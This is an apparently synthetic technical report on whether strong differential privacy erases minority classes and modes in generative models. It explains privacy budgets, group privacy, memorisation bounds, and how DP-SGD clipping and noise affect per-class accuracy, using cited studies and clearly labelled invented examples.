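# Does strong differential privacy erase minority modes in generative models? Per-class accuracy under privacy budgets

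## Differential privacy, synthetic data and how per-class accuracy is measured

Differentially private synthetic data comes from a model whose training provably limits how much any one real record can influence the result. Suppose a hospital holds 10,000 scans, 50 of which show a rare disease, and cannot share them with outside researchers. It can instead use differential privacy to train a generator, a model that produces new data resembling its training data, and release only synthetic scans, which the researchers use to build a diagnostic tool. The tool may not recognise the rare disease, because differential privacy makes the generator's output nearly insensitive to any single patient and only 50 patients in the hospital's data have the disease. The synthetic scans might include good examples of the disease, poor ones or none, and a summary of their overall quality could look much the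 same in each case.

### The privacy guarantee

Artificial data is not private merely because it is artificial. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey of the methods, call the opposite belief a dangerous misconception: generative models can memorise training records and give them back almost unchanged. Differential privacy replaces the hope with a condition on the training procedure. Let M be a randomised procedure, here the whole training run, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

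Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The condition holds in both directions, so D can be the hospital's data with or without a particular patient. Training would have been almost as likely to produce the same generator had she never visited the hospital.

The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget. δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit, and it must be well below 1/N, where N is the number of records. With 10,000 scans and δ = 1/10,000, a procedure that picked one scan at random and published it whole would satisfy the condition. Ponomareva and colleagues give N^(−1.1) as a typical setting, which is about 0.00004 for the hospital. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If the hospital protects single scans, a patient who contributed five gets weaker protection than a patient who contributed one, and the guarantee weakens in the same way for groups of patients.

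ε is harder to get a feel for. Ted, in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a post on a blog about privacy research, translates it into a limit on what an attacker can come to believe. The attacker knows every record except one and wants to know whether a particular person is in the data. If the attacker starts with a suspicion p, then (leaving δ aside) no output can raise it above e^ε·p / (e^ε·p + 1 − p). Here is that limit at the three budgets that recur in the literature on private image generators:

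| ε | e^ε | Highest belief, starting from 10% | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 12% | 55% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 23% | 73% |
| 10 | 22,026 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

At ε = 0.2 an attacker learns almost nothing, and at ε = 1 what they can learn is still quite limited. At ε = 10 the formal guarantee provides almost no protection.

Researchers label these budgets differently. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes ε = 0.2, 1 and 10 as high, moderate and low privacy. A widely used guide, *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), counts anything up to 1 as strong and anything up to 10 as reasonable for many applications. In another post, Ted finds it surprising that large values are so common in real deployments, since ε = 7 already allows an attacker's suspicion to rise from 10% to more than 99%. Part of the explanation is that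 this limit assumes the worst case, in which the attacker knows everybody else's record, and real attackers usually know far less. Still, a result at ε = 10 is not evidence about strong privacy, which usually means ε of about 1 or less.

The privacy guarantee also covers anything computed from the released generator without going back to the original scans. Let f be such a computation. Its result f(M(D)) lands in a set S exactly when M(D) lands in T, the set of generators that f maps into S. The inequality already covers T, so f(M(D)) satisfies the same (ε, δ) condition. This property is called post-processing, and it lets the hospital draw a million scans from its generator, or draw only scans of the rare disease, without weakening the privacy guarantee. But a user who wants to repair the rare class after training has only what the generator learned about that class. More samples will not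 restore detail lost to the noise. That requires outside data or using more of the privacy budget on the original scans.

### The generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. A known weakness is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output that the discriminator mistakes for real. Private versions apply differential privacy to the discriminator, using either DP-SGD, which clips gradients and adds noise at each training step, or PATE, which releases only a noisy vote among many separately trained models. Dockhorn and colleagues suspect that DP-SGD makes mode collapse worse, but they give this as a reason for choosing another kind of model and do not test it.

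Their alternative is the diffusion model. Training adds random noise to real images at many strengths and teaches one network to remove it. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. Dockhorn and colleagues give two reasons why this should suit private training. The training objective is a plain regression, which avoids the instability of training two networks against each other, and each denoising step is an easier function to learn than a GAN's mapping from random numbers to an image in one step. Ease of learning matters more than usual here because every training step uses some of the privacy budget, which limits the number of steps. Ponomareva and colleagues report that the dominant approach is now to train on a large public image collection without privacy, then fine-tune privately on the sensitive data. That could matter a lot for rare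 classes, since public images may supply features that a model cannot learn from fifty private scans.

For tables of records, such as census or discharge data, the best private methods are usually graphical models. These methods pick a graph that links columns to one another (age to diagnosis, diagnosis to length of stay) and measure the joint frequencies along those links, adding randomness to the choice of graph and noise to the measurements. They then generate synthetic records column by column, following the links. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) compares three such methods. MST uses a tree; PrivBayes uses a directed network in which a column can depend on several others; AIM uses an undirected graph of limited size. The analysis separates two sources of error. If a group's true pattern needs more links than the graph allows, the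 model gets that group wrong at any privacy budget, even without noise. If the graph is adequate, the model can still get a group wrong because it estimates the frequencies from few records and then adds noise to them. A small group with an unusual pattern is prone to both kinds of error.

Any of these generators can be class-conditional, meaning that the user supplies a label and the generator produces an example to match. The hospital can then request 5,000 scans with the disease and 5,000 without it, so neither class can be missing or underrepresented in number. For this reason, Andrey and colleagues call producing minority records trivial for the methods they study. But the scans labelled as diseased may still be blurred, ordinary healthy scans, or copies of a single convincing scan.

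The way a diffusion model uses class labels can itself reduce the variety of its samples. The usual technique, classifier-free guidance, combines the network's predictions with and without the label, and a guidance strength sets how far the output leans towards the label. Stronger guidance gives clearer images, but Dockhorn and colleagues note that it also pushes samples further towards the typical examples of the class and reduces diversity.

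### What it can mean to erase a mode

A mode is a cluster of similar examples in the data, while a class is a label attached to examples. Suppose the hospital's rare disease takes two forms, with 40 scans showing a shadow high in the lung and 10 showing one low down. The disease is then one class with two modes. The other 9,950 scans will also contain small clusters that no label identifies, perhaps a few dozen healthy patients with an unusual chest shape.

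A claim that strong privacy erases minority modes could be about the number of examples. Size distortion is the difference between a class's share of the synthetic data and its share of the real data, and it can be measured by counting, without a classifier. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022) measure it separately from accuracy in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*. In one extreme case, they cut the digit 8 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to a tenth of the size of the largest class, and a GAN with PATE then produced no 8s.

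The claim could instead be about quality. In that case, the synthetic data contains plenty of scans with the rare label, but noise in training has blurred the features that distinguish the disease, so a classifier trained on them learns the wrong features or none at all.

The remaining possibility is that the model loses variety inside a class, which good-looking examples can hide. Dockhorn and colleagues showed a mild form of this in a small experiment without privacy. They trained a GAN and a diffusion model on points from nine round clusters in the plane. In the real data, 39.4% of points lie within one standard deviation of a cluster's centre, compared with 37.2% for the diffusion model and 56.8% for the GAN. Almost every GAN point belonged to one of the clusters, but too many were near the centre. In a more severe case, the hospital would get a thousand excellent scans of the upper-lung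 form and none of the lower-lung form.

Per-class accuracy is the share of a class's real test examples that a classifier trained on the synthetic data labels correctly. It is best at detecting poor-quality synthetic examples. It also detects when a class is missing entirely, because a classifier trained without examples of a class will never predict it, but it may not reveal a moderate shortage. With a class-conditional generator, the experimenter sets the number of examples per class, which hides any distortion in class sizes that private training would otherwise have produced.

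Per-class accuracy only partly reveals lost variety within a class. If the lower-lung form vanishes and the classifier misses every case of it, accuracy for the disease falls by about 20 points, because that form makes up a fifth of the cases. A general blurring of both forms that makes the classifier miss one case in five would produce the same drop. If the two forms look enough alike, the classifier may diagnose the missing one anyway, and accuracy will not change. The loss of a small cluster inside a large class is even harder to detect: misclassifying all 70 unusual scans among 7,000 healthy ones lowers that class's accuracy by only one point. Dockhorn and colleagues found that accuracy fell by roughly similar amounts for most digits as they tightened the budget, and concluded that their model covers all modes of the data. The even decline is good evidence that no digit disappeared, but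 much weaker evidence that the model kept the different ways of writing a 7.

### From generator to per-class accuracy

To measure per-class accuracy, the experimenter trains the private generator on real data, draws a synthetic dataset from it, and trains an ordinary classifier on the synthetic data. This last step needs no further privacy protection, because of the post-processing property of differential privacy. The classifier then labels real examples that were not used to train the generator, and the experimenter computes its accuracy on each class. Dockhorn and colleagues used 60,000 synthetic images, 54,000 to train the classifier and 6,000 to choose which saved version of it to keep. They tried larger synthetic datasets and found no significant gain.

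Classifier accuracy depends on the sampler as well as the generator. Dockhorn and colleagues sampled from the same MNIST model, trained at ε = 0.2, with two sampler settings. Classifier accuracy was 71.9% with one setting and 86.3% with the other, though the privacy guarantee was identical. The setting with lower accuracy used stronger guidance and more randomness. It also produced better images as measured by Fréchet Inception Distance (61.9 against 104), which compares the statistics of real and synthetic image sets and is better when lower. Too little variety in those images is one plausible reason for the lower accuracy, though the experiment does not isolate it. A difference of a few points between two private generators may therefore be due as much to the sampler as to the privacy method.

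Measured accuracy also varies by chance. Ganev and colleagues train ten generators for each setting and draw ten datasets from each, which gives a hundred classifiers. They use logistic regression, a simple linear method, so that the classifier adds no randomness. Controlling for chance matters most for rare classes because they also have the fewest test examples. If a classifier correctly identifies 80% of a class's test examples, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way with 100 examples and about 25 with 10.

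To see why accuracy is measured by class, suppose the hospital sets aside a test set of 10,000 real scans, chosen so that 100 of them (1%) show the rare disease. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Class | Real test scans | Accuracy, classifier trained on real scans | Accuracy, classifier trained on synthetic scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 7,000 | 95% | 95% |
| Pneumonia | 2,000 | 90% | 90% |
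| Fracture | 900 | 85% | 85% |
| Rare disease | 100 | 80% | 0% |
| All scans | 10,000 | 92.95% | 92.15% |

The synthetic data has lost the disease completely, but overall accuracy has fallen by only 0.8 points, which most readers would attribute to noise. A class with 1% of the test scans can never change overall accuracy by more than one point. An equally weighted average of the four class accuracies would make the loss visible, dropping from 87.5% to 67.5%, but readers still could not tell which class was responsible.

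Per-class accuracy can also mislead, because it measures only recall, the share of a class's true cases that the classifier finds. A classifier that diagnosed the rare disease in every patient would score 100% on that class. Class-conditional generators can inflate recall in a similar way. If the hospital releases as many diseased scans as healthy ones, a classifier trained on them will tend to over-diagnose, and the rare class will look better than it should. Ganev and colleagues examine both recall and precision, the share of positive diagnoses that are correct.

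### Comparing the cost across classes

Once there is an accuracy for each class, with and without privacy, somebody has to decide what an uneven cost is. The most direct measure is the privacy cost of a class: its accuracy under a non-private or weakly private baseline minus its accuracy at the budget in question. One can also divide that drop by the starting accuracy, or ignore the individual drops and track the gap between the best and the worst class. These sound like variations on one idea, but they can point in opposite directions. Another invented example:

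| | Common class | Rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, non-private generator | 96% | 40% |
| Accuracy, ε = 1 | 76% | 25% |
| Absolute drop | 20 points | 15 points |
| Relative drop | 21% | 38% |

Privacy has lowered accuracy by more percentage points for the common class, but the relative drop is almost twice as large for the rare class. The accuracy gap between the classes has narrowed from 56 points to 51, which looks like progress towards equality.

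Each of these measures is valid for a different question. Among 100 patients from each class, privacy adds 20 missed diagnoses in the common class and 15 in the rare one. The private system misses more than a third of the rare cases that the non-private system caught. The gap is the least useful measure, since it would shrink to zero if accuracy fell to zero in every class. The best thing to report is the absolute drop together with the starting accuracy, because a reader can calculate the other measures from them, and because a class that starts at 40% can lose at most 40 points.

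Andrey and colleagues formally define disparate impact in terms of absolute drops. For each group, they measure the change in usefulness when synthetic data replaces real data. Disparate impact occurs when the changes for any two groups differ by more than a chosen tolerance. If the baseline in the example were a classifier trained on real data, the difference would be 5 points, with the common class worse affected. The definition does not require equal accuracy, so a classifier that is much worse for one group can satisfy it if training on real data would have produced the same gap.

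Their baseline is the real data, and that choice matters as much as the arithmetic. A comparison with real data counts all errors against the generator, including those unrelated to privacy, such as errors from a graph too simple for the data. A comparison with the same generator trained without privacy isolates the effect of privacy, but it can hide a severe failure. In the experiment by Ganev and colleagues, one GAN produced no 8s with or without privacy, so comparing it with its non-private version would show no loss of 8s.

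## What the privacy guarantee itself requires for small groups

A private generator can lose a group because of its design, as did the GAN that produced no 8s with or without private training. Other losses follow from the definition of differential privacy itself, so no design can avoid them. The definition limits the influence of one record, and its effect on a small class or mode depends on how that limit grows as records are added.

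### From one record to a group

Let D₀ be the hospital's data without some group of k scans. Add the scans one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₖ. Each dataset differs from the one before it by a single record, so the definition applies at every step:

Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Dₖ₋₁) ∈ S] + δ.

The same inequality bounds the probability on the right in terms of the next smaller dataset, and k substitutions lead back to D₀. Each step contributes another factor of e^ε and another δ:

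Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

This property is group privacy, and Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, a tutorial on the theory, proves it in this way.

Let S be the outcome that the synthetic data contains scans like the group's. Suppose S would have a probability of 1% without the group, because a few other scans look similar. At ε = 0.2, including the group's five scans multiplies that probability by at most e^(5 × 0.2) = e, which raises it to at most 2.7%. The δ term adds at most about 0.03 percentage points at the hospital's δ of 0.00004. So the synthetic data will contain no scans like these in at least 97% of training runs, however good the generator is.

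The limit loosens quickly as the group grows. The table starts from the same 1% and omits δ. "None" means the formula gives more than 100%.

| Records in the group | Limit at ε = 0.2 | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 2.7% | none |
| 3 | 1.8% | 20% | none |
| 5 | 2.7% | none | none |
| 10 | 7.4% | none | none |
| 20 | 55% | none | none |
| 50 | none | none | none |
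| 6,000 | none | none | none |

For a class of 6,000 records at ε = 0.2, the factor is e^1200, and the bound is empty. (Applying the definition in the other direction still forces some chance of absence, but for five records at ε = 1 it is only 0.7%.)

The guarantee's bound for a group of 1/ε records is a factor of e, so 1/ε is a convenient rule of thumb for the largest group that the guarantee forces to be nearly invisible. This is five records at ε = 0.2 and one record at ε = 1. At ε = 10 the guarantee does not force even one record to be hard to see. The cut-off is not sharp, because a group that would be very unlikely to appear by chance stays constrained at somewhat larger sizes. However, Vadhan notes that, because of δ, the guarantee gives no protection beyond about ln(1/δ)/ε records. For the hospital, that is about 50 records at ε = 0.2 and 10 at ε = 1.

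### An empty bound is not a promise

Group privacy puts an upper bound on the probability that a group appears in the output. Where that bound is vacuous, the group may appear, but the guarantee doesn't require it to. A generator that ignores the hospital's data and prints grey squares satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and learns nothing about a class of any size. Large classes can be learned under strong privacy. Classifiers trained on images from the diffusion model of Dockhorn and colleagues reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 1, but that result depends on their method and doesn't follow from the bound.

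A private method can hide many groups that the privacy guarantee doesn't require it to hide. A noisy table of counts, one of the simplest private methods, illustrates this. Vadhan describes two versions. In the basic one, the hospital fixes a list of diagnoses in advance and adds random noise, typically of size 2/ε, to the count of each, including those with no patients. At ε = 0.2 the noise is about 10, so a disease with 50 scans remains clearly visible.

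The other version suits cases where the list of possible categories is enormous. It adds noise only to the categories that occur in the data, which creates a new leak because listing a category with one patient would reveal that patient. To prevent this, the method resets every noisy count below 2·ln(2/δ)/ε + 1 to zero. With the hospital's δ, the threshold is about 109 at ε = 0.2, so the disease almost always disappears. Both versions have the same ε and the same 50 scans, ten times as many as the 1/ε rule would hide.

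Even a method that preserves group counts well can fail for very small groups. Andrey and colleagues point out that one record changes one group count by only 1, so group shares stay accurate even under small budgets. They use a hundredth of the privacy budget for these counts, which at ε = 1 means noise of about 100 records. That noise is negligible for a census group of 20,000 but far too large for the hospital's group of 50.

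Positive theorems about private synthetic data also allow small groups to disappear. Vadhan describes an algorithm, due to Blum and colleagues, that produces a private synthetic dataset in which every proportion in a large family is correct to within an additive error α. If α is 1% and the disease accounts for 0.5% of the scans, a synthetic dataset without the disease can still meet this accuracy guarantee.

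### Why rare cases call for memorising

Group privacy limits what a generator can produce. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives an argument for a separate limit on how accurate a private model can be on rare cases. The argument starts from the observation that each class is a mixture of subpopulations, which this report calls modes. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common, and there is a long tail of rare ones.

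In a dataset of n records, many of the rare subpopulations occur exactly once. Some of these single examples come from subpopulations that make up about 1/n of the underlying distribution. Similar examples will appear in the test data, so learning the label from the one training example improves test accuracy. Others are outliers that will practically never recur. A single example is not enough to distinguish the two kinds, so the only way to learn the useful ones is to fit them all.

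Feldman shows that the expected error of any learning algorithm is at least the best achievable error plus τ for each training example that it fails to fit and that is the only one from its subpopulation. Here τ is the expected share of the data that comes from such an example's subpopulation. Suppose 50,000 records are drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on). About 17% of the records are then the only one from their subpopulation, and τ is about 0.47/n, where n is the number of records. With ten balanced classes, a model that does not fit these records has an error about 7 points above the best possible error of about 15%.

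Differential privacy limits how much a model can memorise individual examples. Feldman measures memorisation as the probability that the model labels an example correctly when the example is in the training data, minus the same probability when it is not. If the best guess at a label, made without seeing the example, is right with probability q, then a private model labels it correctly with probability at most e^ε·q + δ. With ten equally likely labels, that cap is 12% at ε = 0.2 and 27% at ε = 1, and it reaches 100% at about ε = 2.3. For a subpopulation of k examples, group privacy raises the factor e^ε to e^(kε). At ε = 0.2, the cap is therefore 27% for five examples, and there is no cap for twelve.

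The theorem concerns classifiers, not image generators, but the standard test of a generator trains a classifier on its synthetic data. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so this classifier is as private as the generator if it is trained only on the generator's output. Feldman's cap then applies to the classifier's per-class accuracy.

The argument rests on some strong assumptions. A substantial share of the data must lie in subpopulations with a frequency near 1/n; Feldman proves that if none do, ignoring the single examples adds almost no error. The labels of rare cases must also be hard to predict from other data, which may not hold if the two forms of the disease look alike or if the model was pretrained on public images. Fitting one example must also improve predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the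 Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, it is unclear how far such theoretical settings carry over to typical datasets.

Feldman also calculates how unevenly privacy can reduce accuracy across groups. In one example, two groups each have 5,000 subpopulations, but one has 50,000 records and the other has 10,000. A limit on memorisation equivalent to ε ≈ 1.8 adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. Error also rises more for a more varied group of the same size. With 50,000 records, a group with 25,000 subpopulations gains 3.1 points of error, compared with 1.5 for a group with 5,000. The relative increase in the first example is greater for the larger group, because its best possible error starts at 1.8%, compared with 11.3% for the smaller group. The limit therefore nearly doubles the larger group's error and raises the smaller group's by less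 than a third.

### Privacy and equal accuracy

Several authors have tried to prove that privacy and equal treatment of groups conflict outright. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, report cases in which privacy rules out exactly equal false-positive and false-negative rates across groups, even for an algorithm with full access to the underlying distribution. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, argues that their proof has a gap and proves a stronger statement. A differentially private algorithm with δ = 0 that is guaranteed to output an approximately fair classifier can output only constant classifiers, which give everyone the same label.

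The proof uses the same chain of datasets as group privacy. With δ = 0, if the algorithm can output a classifier on one dataset, it can output that classifier on every other dataset, because the two probabilities differ by at most a factor of e^(kε). A fair algorithm can therefore output only classifiers that are fair on every possible population. For any non-constant classifier, Agarwal constructs a population on which it is grossly unfair, so a fair algorithm can output only constant classifiers.

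This result is a weaker obstacle than it looks. It holds for any finite ε, whether 0.1 or 1,000, so it cannot measure the harm from strong privacy. It also requires δ to be exactly zero and fairness to hold with certainty. Private image generators normally have a positive δ, and Cummings and colleagues also prove that a private learner can be approximately fair with high probability.

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, drop both conditions and get a result close to the 1/ε rule. They show that if a subpopulation occurs fewer than about (ln 2)/ε times in the training data, a private classifier mislabels it with a probability greater than a third of the error rate of random guessing. With ten equally likely labels, that probability is above 30%. The result assumes that δ is small and that the labels of other subpopulations give no information about this one's.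 At ε = 0.2 it covers subpopulations that occur fewer than three times, and at ε = 1 it covers none.

They also conclude that for ε below 1.11 there are distributions on which a private algorithm with less than 2.5% overall error is at least 50 percentage points worse on the minority group than overall. This result deserves less weight because it assumes that the algorithm makes no mistakes on any subpopulation that occurs more than once, which group privacy rules out. Changing the labels of two records would have to raise the probability of some answer from 0 to 1, but at these budgets it can raise it from 0 to at most 4%. A more general version of the theorem allows some mistakes, but it still requires good accuracy just above the (ln 2)/ε threshold, where Feldman's cap on accuracy is low. For example, the cap is 22% for four records at ε = 0.2 and ten equally likely labels.

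Sanyal and colleagues also prove that extreme privacy can close the gap, because large groups then fail too. By their formula, this happens at an ε of about 0.0001 for a dataset with eight large groups of 6,000 records each and 12,000 records in the tail. The 1/ε rule gives a similar value of 1/6,000, or about 0.00017. Nobody trains generators anywhere near that budget, so if a private generator loses a class of 6,000 records, the method is responsible, not the privacy guarantee.

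Size alone does not determine which small groups private training harms. Sanyal and colleagues divided CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labelled with attributes such as hair colour, into small subpopulations using two different sets of attributes. The subpopulation sizes were distributed very similarly, but private training greatly widened the accuracy gap for one set and not for the other. For synthetic data, Andrey and colleagues expect the noise to favour majority groups in most cases, but say that in general one cannot predict whether it will widen or narrow the differences between groups.

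### A person, a mode and a class

The k in e^(kε) counts the units the hospital has chosen to protect, such as scans or patients. Suppose it protects patients instead of scans, and a mode of ten scans comes from two patients. At ε = 0.2, their data can raise the mode's chance of appearing from 1% to at most 1.5%. If ten different patients had contributed one scan each, the limit would be 7.4%. Protecting patients instead of scans therefore makes it easier to lose a mode that comes from only a few people.

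A mode can also disappear while its class remains. Suppose the hospital uses the thresholded counts at ε = 1 and lists the two forms of the rare disease separately. The threshold is now about 23, so the upper-lung form, with 40 scans, almost always stays in the table, and the lower-lung form, with 10, almost always drops out. Someone who checks only whether the disease is present will not notice that one form is missing.

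There is some evidence that private classifiers lose the unusual members of a class in the same way. Feldman reproduces images, from a study by Carlini and colleagues, of digits that a non-private model classifies correctly but that are hardest for a private one. The hardest 3s are oddly shaped or atypical and the easiest are ordinary, so the private model still learned the digit but lost some of the ways people write it.

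Such losses are hardest to detect in large classes. At ε = 0.2, a limit of 7.4% applies to ten unusual patients in a class of 6,000, but no limit applies to the class as a whole. Losing those ten would barely change the accuracy for the class.

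## How private training methods treat a rare class

The privacy guarantee requires a generator to hide only a handful of records, even at ε = 0.2, so what happens to a class of several hundred depends on the training method. Among DP-SGD, PATE and graphical models built from noisy counts, one method can shrink a small class while another inflates it.

### DP-SGD: four images against the noise

A neural network learns by gradient descent. For each training example i, the software computes a gradient gᵢ, which has one number per parameter and gives the direction in which the error on that example grows fastest. Training then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. The gradient tends to be long for examples that the network handles badly.

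DP-SGD changes this procedure in two places. Dockhorn and colleagues write the update for a random batch of B examples as

θ ← θ − (η/B) · [Σ clip(gᵢ) + C·z], where clip(g) = min(1, C/‖g‖) · g.

θ stands for the parameters and η for the learning rate. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C to length C, so no single example can change the sum by more than C. The entries of z are independent random numbers with standard deviation σ, the noise multiplier, so the noise has a typical size of σC in any direction. This is enough to mask one contribution of length C.

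With a batch of 4,096 images, a clipping length of 1 and a noise multiplier of 10, a class with 10% of the data supplies about 410 gradients. If they all have length 1 and point the same way, they add up to about 410 in that direction, where the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A class with 0.1% of the data supplies about 4 gradients, so even in this best case its contribution is less than half the size of the noise. About one batch in 60 contains no example of the rarer class.

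Over T steps, a steady pull from the rare class adds up to about 4T, while the noise grows only as 10√T because it is independent at each step and partly cancels. After 100 steps, the rare class's pull is about 4 times the noise and the common class's pull is about 410 times the noise. Both ratios are ten times what they were after one step.

For a fixed ε, however, the noise multiplier has to rise roughly as √T, which cancels the gain. Dockhorn and colleagues trained their MNIST diffusion model for 300 epochs (passes over the data), or about 4,400 steps, with batches of 4,096 and a clipping length of 1. The table combines their noise multipliers with the best-case arithmetic above for a full-sized class of 6,000 images and a hypothetical class of 60.

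| ε | Noise multiplier | Pull ÷ noise in one step, 6,000 images | Pull ÷ noise in one step, 60 images | Pull ÷ noise over the whole run, 60 images | Images needed to match the noise over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82.5 | 5 | 0.05 | 3 | 18 |
| 1 | 18.3 | 22 | 0.2 | 15 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 165 | 1.6 | 109 | fewer than 1 |

The values in the last column are roughly four times 1/ε, the rule of thumb for the largest group that the privacy guarantee must hide. By this measure, DP-SGD loses fairly little beyond what the guarantee requires, and a class of 60 examples should have a detectable effect on the model even at ε = 0.2.

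The assumption that all of a class's gradients agree does not hold here. Only 10 of the hospital's scans help the model learn the features that distinguish the lower-lung form from every other scan, however many scans share the disease label. At ε = 0.2, those 10 scans are below the break-even figure of 18, while the 40 scans of the upper-lung form are above it.

A diffusion model stores a learned vector for each class label. The model can learn the general look of a scan from the common classes, but it can learn a rare class's vector only from that class's images, while privacy noise is added to the vector at every step. An image's gradient also depends on how much random noise training mixes into the image. Dockhorn and colleagues average the gradient over several such mixtures of each image before clipping. This steadies the gradient without weakening the privacy guarantee, since clipping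 still caps the image's total contribution. Averaging probably helps a class with four images in a batch the most, because it has so few images over which this variation could average out.

### What clipping does to a badly learned class

In ordinary training, a class the network handles badly produces large gradients, which partly make up for its having few examples. Suppose the network already handles the common class well, so that its 410 gradients have length 0.5, while the four gradients of the rare class have length 20. If the gradients within each class point in the same direction, they sum to a length of 205 for the common class and 80 for the rare class. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of 1 leaves the common class's sum at 205 and cuts the rare class's to 4. The error on the rare class is as large as before, but the training update now does much less to reduce it.

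Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, first demonstrated the resulting harm, in classifiers rather than generators. They cut the digit 8 in MNIST from 5,851 training images to 500, left about 6,000 of each other digit, and trained a small image classifier with and without DP-SGD. They chose 8 because the non-private model missed it most often, and compared it with 2, which the model rarely confuses with 8. DP-SGD at ε = 6.23 lowered accuracy from 97% to 77% on the 8s and from 99% to 98% on the 2s.

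The researchers then tested clipping and noise separately. Accuracy on the 8s was 93% with either one alone (neither version is private), but 77% with both. Their measurements of gradient length suggest why. With both, the average gradient for the 8s reached a length of 170 and was still at 110 after 60 epochs, while the average for the common digits fell from 23 to 11. Noise alone did little damage because the unclipped gradients of the 8s were large enough to overcome it. Clipping alone still let small, consistent updates accumulate. When the two were combined, clipping made the gradients of the 8s too small to stand out from the noise.

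When the researchers cut the 8s further, to 50 images, the classifier did not learn the class at any ε below 10. Noise in one direction cannot explain this failure, because in a best-case calculation for their settings, the pull of 50 images is about 33 times the noise over the whole run. A better explanation is that reducing errors on 8s means accepting more errors on 3s and 9s, and after clipping, 50 images have almost no influence on that tradeoff.

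Changing the settings did not remove the gap between the two digits. At every tested budget with ε below 10, the gap was at least 20 points for the private model, compared with less than 3 for the non-private one. Longer training used more of the budget without closing the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but raised ε and lowered overall accuracy.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained models to predict the next word in Reddit posts, a task closer to generation than the digit tests. The private models, which had a weaker privacy guarantee than in those tests, reached more than 18% accuracy, close to the non-private model's 18.3%, but used a smaller range of words. The researchers attribute this to the same mechanism. Simple texts produce small updates that survive clipping and reinforce one another, whereas unusual texts produce large updates that do not.

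### Clipping changes the direction of learning

Clipping might do harm by making steps shorter or by turning them in the wrong direction. Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that direction matters more. For example, a batch might contain nine common examples whose gradients have length 1 and point east, and one rare example whose gradient has length 9 and points north. Their sum points north-east. After clipping at length 1, the sum is nine parts east and one part north, only about 6 degrees away from due east. A higher learning rate can easily compensate for a shorter step but not for a wrong direction, and the error builds up over training because clipping shortens the gradients of the same kinds of example at every step.

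To test this, they trained digit classifiers without noise, again with few 8s, and introduced one kind of error at a time. Accuracy on the 8s was 93.5% with only the length error and 84.1% with only the direction error. Accuracy on the 2s changed little (99.0% against 96.8%).

Their remedy is to shrink every gradient in the batch by the same factor. In the example, dividing all ten gradients by 9 restores the north-east direction. The price is that the sum falls from a length of 12.7 to 1.4 while the noise stays the same size. In their version, which they call DPSGD-Global-Adapt, training keeps a private running estimate of the longest gradient and uses it to set the factor. At ε = 5.90, with the 8s at about 1% of the data, the classifiers scored as follows:

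| Training | Accuracy on 2 | Accuracy on 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-private | 98.0% | 84.3% |
| DP-SGD | 89.0% | 26.3% |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 92.0% | 65.5% |

The 26.3% for ordinary DP-SGD is surprising next to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's 77%. The two experiments had almost the same ε, the same noise multiplier, clipping length and number of epochs, and similar numbers of 8s, but they differed in the network, among other details. The accuracy lost to privacy at a given ε therefore depends on the whole training set-up, so it may not be due to ε alone.

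Esipova and colleagues are only partly right when they argue that noise is a minor cause of the harm because it has no preferred direction and tends to cancel out over training. Random drift that averages to zero can still hurt a group whose error is sensitive to drift. The analysis by Tran and colleagues that they build on includes a noise term for each group, which grows with the square of the noise multiplier and with the curvature of the group's error, meaning how sharply the error rises as the parameters drift. Esipova and colleagues also test only ε between 2.27 and 5.90. By the arithmetic above, noise at ε = 0.2 is about 12 times as large, relative to a class's pull, as in the digit experiment of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov. Noise may well matter more than direction under strong privacy, and neither set of experiments tests that.

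Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov emphasised small groups, though they also mentioned complex ones, and later work has looked further at factors other than size. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, found that a group's loss of accuracy also depends on how much its gradients are clipped, so a large group with long gradients can lose more than a small one. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical analysis, identifies the strength of a group's distinguishing features as another source of unequal harm, alongside clipping and imbalance. Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, likewise conclude that rarity alone does not explain which groups degrade in private diffusion models of faces.

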